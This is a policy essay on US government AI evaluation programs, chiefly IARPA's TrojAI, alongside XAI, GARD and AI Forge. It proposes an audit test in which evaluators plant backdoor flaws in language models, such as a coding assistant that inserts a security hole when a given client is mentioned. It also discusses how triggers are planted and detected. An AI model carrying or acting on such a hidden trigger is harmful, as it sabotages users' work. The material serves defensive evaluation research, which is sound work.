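Reese and colleagues list 27 collections dated from June 2020 to December 2024, containing 19,264 models in total. The first contained small image classifiers. Later ones covered text, object detection, simulated agents, malware detection and language models with up to 9 billion parameters. IARPA extended the program in 2022 and added a second task, removing a trigger without ruining the model.

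| | XAI | GARD | TrojAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the test problems | Mostly the teams | The evaluator | The evaluators |
| Where the systems ran | On the teams' computers (planned) | On a shared testbed | On NIST's server |
| Who attacked | Nobody | A testbed team, with published attacks | The evaluators, who planted the triggers |
| What teams knew beforehand | Their own problem | The scenarios and attacks | Sample models, but not the test models |
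| Public scores for each team | No | No | Yes |

The hidden sets worked as intended. In the February 2021 round, one team's early detectors scored very well on the public models but poorly on the hidden ones. Its next version did worse on the public models and better on the hidden ones, so the team had stopped relying on quirks of the training set. In the cases Reese and colleagues examined, scores on the test set were not noticeably better than on the holdout, which suggests that teams had not used repeated submissions to tune their detectors to the test set.

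However, success in one round often did not carry over to the next, even when both rounds used image classifiers. NIST's *Results*, a page of the leaderboard's documentation, warns that a score describes performance only on the dataset tested. In a language-model round in April 2024, four teams perfectly separated the sabotaged models from the clean ones, but there were only 12 test models, and every planted trigger worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on models with less reliable triggers, the scores fell, in the worst case to about chance. A similar change made little difference in an earlier round on question answering.

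The most successful detectors used trigger inversion, which works backward from a model to find an input that sets off the hidden behavior. Nobody found a way to guarantee that a trigger was gone, and Reese and colleagues consider the existing detection methods computationally infeasible for today's largest language models. The program's own manager, evaluators and research teams wrote the report, but they disclose the program's failures.

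### Is the problem ready for a common task?

A common task requires systems that do the same job and an answer key that the sponsor can trust. TrojAI met the first requirement because every detector produced a probability, but its answer key was flawed. Models trained on ordinary data can learn bad shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit a shortcut much like a planted trigger. A detector that flagged such a model had found a real weakness, but NIST's key counted it as a false alarm.

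A common task introduced early lets researchers compete before they agree on the best measure, so they may put their effort into the wrong thing. TrojAI's first main measure was cross-entropy, which gives a detector a penalty of −ln(*p*) for each model, where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct answer. If a model is clean, the penalty is 0.69 for a detector that gives it a 50% chance of being sabotaged, 2.3 for one that gives it 90%, and 4.6 for one that gives it 99%. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned to cap them, which avoided the worst penalties but made the detectors no better at telling sabotaged models from clean ones. IARPA eventually switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen sabotaged model above a randomly chosen clean one.

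When researchers still disagree about what success means, as they do in explainability, it is safer to begin with shared procedures and let each team work on its own problem. The risk is that the teams never move on to a common problem. A sponsor can reduce this risk by writing the date of the first common test into the contracts. DARPA's Intrinsic Market Resilience program, which looks for exploitable weaknesses in the rules of financial and energy markets, has a similar sequence. Its teams will start with a market they select, move on to markets DARPA selects, and finish with markets suggested by likely users, according to The Vanguard USA's *DARPA IMR program targets weaknesses in market designs*. This schedule resembles the one DARPA first drew up for XAI.

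### Who sets and hides the tests

Research teams know their subject best, so they can often propose more realistic tests than a government office can, but they also have an interest in proposing tests they will pass. An evaluator can take suggestions from the teams and make the final choice itself, as DARPA planned for GARD. The evaluator should also be barred from competing, as in DARPA's market program, where a research team may not serve as the independent evaluator.

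When the tests are hidden, researchers learn less from a failure because they can't inspect it, and they have to turn experimental code into software that runs unattended on someone else's machine. NIST ran a separate server with a few public models so that teams could find such faults before an official submission. It also published much of its material. As the program went on, it gave teams fewer examples, from 1,000 training models in the first round to 12 in the April 2024 round. Reese and colleagues explain that the evaluators wanted to push teams toward detectors that work with little data, as a real buyer's detector would have to.

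### Who plays the attacker

GARD's rule against new attacks largely excluded attacks designed for a particular defense. TrojAI's evaluators did better in one respect, because they could plant kinds of triggers the teams had not seen. But they chose the triggers to cover a range of cases, and Reese and colleagues list adaptive triggers among the subjects that still need work.

The contestants could attack each other. In the Evasive Trojans track of *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, a separate competition, entrants took the attacker's side. Using contestants as attackers produces inventive attacks cheaply, but the strength of the test depends on who enters. A sponsor can instead pay a separate group to study each defense and break it. This is the most expensive option, and scores from different years are harder to compare because the attackers may differ in skill. It is worth the money for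 a security problem, because a test without attackers who adapt to each defense can rank the defenses in the wrong order.

A trigger-removal method can also "win" by wrecking the model. TrojAI's evaluators dealt with this through a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the attack's success removed) × (share of normal accuracy kept)

A method that removes 80% of the attack's success and keeps 90% of the accuracy has a fidelity of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the model had no trigger, only the second factor counts. In one test, a simple method that deletes suspect connections cut the attack's success rate to 24%. It also cut accuracy on healthy models to 51%, a loss that GARD's DFOM would mostly not have captured, and its fidelity was only 0.52.

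### How long the money lasts and who keeps the harness

Long-term funding lets an evaluator repeat a test and follow the field when it changes direction. TrojAI began with image classifiers, and its evaluators could start on language models only after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in February 2023. Without the 2022 extension, the program might have ended with little useful work on the systems that most people now worry about. Short-term funding, however, makes it easier for a sponsor to stop paying teams whose ideas aren't working.

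If a government gives the research teams short contracts and the evaluator a long one, the teams can change from year to year while the test data, the software and the people who understand them stay in place.

A state-run evaluation needs to settle who owns its tools at the start, since the tools from XAI and GARD that survived had a permanent home, a paying customer or very low upkeep. NIST's involvement gave TrojAI a permanent home in a public institution. Under NIST's *License* page, anyone may copy and modify the software NIST wrote. The same page allows NIST staff to use the teams' detectors for internal, unpublished experiments, which is much less than a right to release them to the public. However, IARPA required official submissions to include a way to retrain the detector on new models, so that the detectors would be useful after their rounds ended.

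Even a permanent institution can store evaluation materials casually. In May 2025, NIST released a set of leftover TrojAI models and warned that some might be poorly trained. The catalog entry, NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025), links to a Google Drive folder.

### What the US government is doing in 2026

The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025 (House Science Committee, 2026), called for a DARPA-led program on interpretability, control and robustness, in collaboration with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The plan's stated reason, quoted in Breaking Defense, was that developers often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake.

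The result is AI Forge. In January 2026, DARPA held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for university researchers based partly on this workshop, sets out five challenges in each of the three areas. DARPA plans to revise the guide every six months. The interpretability and robustness challenges cover much of the same ground as XAI and GARD, but for language models and agents. One concerns the risk that automated explanations may be fluent but unfaithful to the model. Another is to develop uniform measures of performance under adaptive attack, which GARD never settled on.

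The guide treats such measures mainly as an output of the funded research. It does not describe a government evaluator who will give every project the same test. DARPA could still add one, and NIST's role would make that easy, but for now the plan looks more like XAI's first phase than TrojAI.

The projects will also be short. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* describes grants of $750,000 to $3 million or more for work lasting up to a year. A Pentagon announcement, reprinted as The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States*, lists $40 million beside the program's name. If all of that went to projects, it would pay for about 13 at $3 million or 53 at $750,000. The $40 million is close to the low end of what DARPA planned to spend on XAI's 11 system-building teams over four years.

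Universities are interested in the program. DARPA's web page for it, *AI Forge*, reports nearly 130 responses to a request for information. A nonprofit will run the forum that selects and manages the research. Progress toward research has been slower. In late August 2026, 13 months after the Action Plan, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions but no open challenges, active projects or published results.

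Other US programs take different approaches. In February 2026, DARPA invited proposals for CLARA, which aims to combine machine learning with formal reasoning so that engineers can verify parts of a system's behavior. DARPA complained that current systems add the reasoning as an afterthought and offer weak assurance (Daigle, 2026, *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*). The Pentagon also awarded $7.5 million over five years to a group of universities studying the mathematics of combining learning with logical rules (Ventsias, 2026, *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation*). The group includes Soheil Feizi, who helped develop the band-voting defense that GARD supported.

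TrojAI has no obvious successor at IARPA. *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities* (Smith, 2026) describes new programs on subjects such as circuit design, slang and locating videos, but none on sabotaged models. Reese and colleagues say other DARPA and IARPA programs are looking to continue the work, but do not name the programs.

### A worked design: finding a planted flaw

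Suppose a government wants to know whether an interpretability tool, meaning software that helps people see how a model reaches its outputs, is useful to auditors. The evaluator plants flaws in some models, has auditors examine the models with and without the tool, and counts the flaws they find in each case. This test has an answer key, as TrojAI did, and human users, as XAI did. The numbers below are illustrative.

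**The task.** An auditor has three hours to find a flaw in a language model. The model might be a coding assistant that leaves a security hole whenever a file mentions a certain client. To get credit, the auditor must describe the flaw and submit an input that triggers it. The evaluator's software then runs the input to confirm that it does. Every auditor works on some models with the tool being evaluated and on others with only standard software. Both conditions include the same written audit procedure and, if auditors are allowed one, the same AI assistant.

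Requiring a working input makes lucky guesses rare. A 2024 contest on interpreting image classifiers shows why that matters. Entrants' tools produced pictures of the hidden triggers in a sabotaged classifier, and 100 people tried to identify each trigger from eight options. With the pictures from one entry, by members of TrojAI's evaluation team, people identified the clownfish trigger 92% of the time but the apple trigger only 3%. Random guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time, so the picture of the apple misled people.

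The task could fail by being too artificial. Auditors who know that half the models contain a planted flaw will search harder than someone doing a routine check. They may also find a real flaw that nobody planted. A panel should review these findings and report them separately instead of scoring them as mistakes.

Each round uses a hidden test set of 80 new models, 40 with a flaw and 40 without. The evaluator starts from openly available models of several designs and gives the clean ones as much extra training, on harmless data, as the flawed ones get. Otherwise a tool could pick out the flawed models by detecting traces of retraining, without finding the flaw itself.

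How the evaluator plants a flaw also affects the results. In TrojAI's language models, a simple statistical probe detected the hidden behavior almost perfectly (ROC-AUC 0.998) when the evaluators had trained the model to give the attacker's response immediately after the trigger. When the response could come anywhere later in the text, the score fell to 0.865. A test that uses only one planting method might therefore reward tools that recognize that method. The evaluator should use several methods and have a second laboratory plant some of the flaws using its own.

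Half of the flaws should come from paid attackers who have studied all the competing tools. Testing every tool on the same flaws, including those aimed at its rivals, keeps the comparison fair. The attackers might plant flaws so faint that nobody finds them under any condition. The sponsor would learn nothing from such flaws, but can catch them with a small pilot.

The main result is the difference in the share of planted flaws that auditors find with and without the tool. The evaluator also reports how often auditors wrongly flag a clean model. Suppose the tool raises the share of flaws found from 40% to 60%, but raises the false alarm rate from 10% to 45%. If 50 of every 1,000 models in real use are flawed, auditors with the tool would find 30 of them instead of 20, but would also raise about 430 false alarms instead of 95. Whether that is a good trade depends on what it costs to investigate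 an alarm, and the sponsor has to decide this before seeing the scores.

**The number of auditors.** A sponsor might assume that a more precise result just takes more people. But a tool may be very good at exposing one kind of flaw and useless for another, so the number of different flaws matters as well. The smallest improvement that the test would detect 80% of the time is roughly

*d* = 2.8 × √[2*v*(1 − *r*) / (*mN*) + τ² / *K*]

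Here *N* is the number of auditors, *K* is the number of flawed models, and *m* is the number of flawed models each auditor examines in each condition. The chance variation in a single audit is *v*, which is 0.24 when auditors find 40% or 60% of flaws. The correlation between two results from the same auditor is *r*, and τ is how much the tool's benefit varies from flaw to flaw. The table assumes *m* = 2, *r* = 0.2 and τ = 0.25.

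| Auditors | Flawed models | Smallest improvement the test would reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 30 percentage points |
| 60 | 10 | 27 points |
| 240 | 10 | 24 points |
| 60 | 40 | 19 points |
| 240 | 40 | 14 points |

With 60 auditors and ten flawed models, quadrupling the number of flawed models improves the test more than quadrupling the number of auditors. With only ten flawed models, the test could not reliably detect an improvement of less than 22 points, however many auditors took part. The design therefore uses 60 auditors and 40 flawed models. Each auditor examines eight models, four with the tool and four without, and two in each set of four are flawed. Half the auditors start with the tool and half without it, in case people improve with practice.

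That adds up to 1,440 hours of auditing for each tool. At an assumed $150 an hour, the auditing would cost $216,000 per tool, or about $1.1 million for five, not counting staff, computing and auditor training. For the 20 flaws from the adaptive attackers alone, the sample is still too small to reliably detect improvements of less than about 27 points. The sponsor also has to recruit real auditors, because a tool designed for specialists may look worse than it is when students use it.

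The evaluator repeats the test every year for five years and publishes most of the old models afterward. It keeps ten flawed models secret and gives them to new auditors each time. If auditors without the tool get better at finding those ten flaws, the auditors or their AI assistants have improved, and the evaluator should not credit new tools for that improvement. These repeated models are the weakest point, because one careless auditor could reveal them. Also, a tool that works on a five-year-old model may not work on a current one.

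The solicitation should name a permanent owner, such as a national measurement institute, and give it the hidden models, the test software and the right to run every submitted tool. The owner would also need money for auditors, because without them the test could cover only what a computer can do alone. Setting aside auditors' pay for two more rounds of testing one tool would cost $432,000 at the assumed rate and give the owner two years to find another sponsor.

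### Should the state lead?

The usual argument for a government program is that it can fund research without needing a quick return. In the AI Forge guide, DARPA argues that companies neglect problems with no immediate commercial payoff, including some that matter for national security. Researchers outside government have made similar points. Joe O'Brien of IAPS, a policy institute, welcomed the Action Plan's program and asked that it include work industry neglects, such as research on how several AI systems interact. The guide includes a challenge on these interactions. But AI Forge projects last a year at most, so longer research will depend on whether DARPA funds good teams again.

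A government evaluator also has no product to sell, and it can draw on institutions experienced in running tests. TrojAI used NIST, a university laboratory, a software institute and a national laboratory. Private funders could hire some of the same people, but a public institute with confidentiality rules would find it easier to get rival companies and universities to hand over software for secret testing. Public leaderboards and published test sets also let outsiders check the sponsor's claims.

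One objection to state leadership is that military needs will decide which safety questions get asked. For example, AI Forge's challenge on systems that keep learning after deployment starts from the position that "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks", and calls for research on making such learning secure. Someone who suspects that a weapon's software should not learn from live data at all would have trouble fitting that question into a proposal. One reply is that good methods developed for the military can also be used elsewhere. XAI's questionnaires work on civilian systems, and speech recognition spread beyond the Navy. This is a fair point about tools, but it only weakly answers the concern about priorities, so a civilian agency should have a real say in choosing the problems. NSF's part in AI Forge could provide this, depending on how much control it has.

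The objection to fixed end dates is easier to answer, because a long contract for the evaluator would keep its staff and software in place, and the research teams would still have deadlines.

Any sponsor, public or private, faces the problem that researchers may work to raise their scores rather than to meet the goal behind them. In TrojAI, hidden holdout sets, new kinds of tests and a willingness to replace bad measures all helped, but none ensured that a method that scored well on one kind of model would also do well on another.

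The hardest objection to answer is that companies own the most capable models. TrojAI's largest model had 9 billion parameters, and Reese and colleagues list larger frontier models among the subjects it did not cover. A tool that works on a small open model may fail on a large private one, and a government evaluator can't find out without the owner's help. DARPA designed AI Forge around this problem. Its program manager, Matthew Marge, said companies have the models and computing power, while universities have the basic research and future talent. According to the guide, university teams will get access to models and computing at the frontier scale. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has argued for formal research agreements between the government and AI companies, partly to test critical systems.

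Voluntary access leaves the companies in control of the evaluation. A company could offer a model without its internal workings, which would rule out many interpretability tools, or withdraw after a bad result. For the planted-flaw test, it would also have to let outsiders retrain its model, or plant the flaws itself and keep them secret from any staff who use the tools. A government should get written agreement on these points before it builds a test around a company's model. Until then, it can run the test on open models and treat the results as evidence about those models only.
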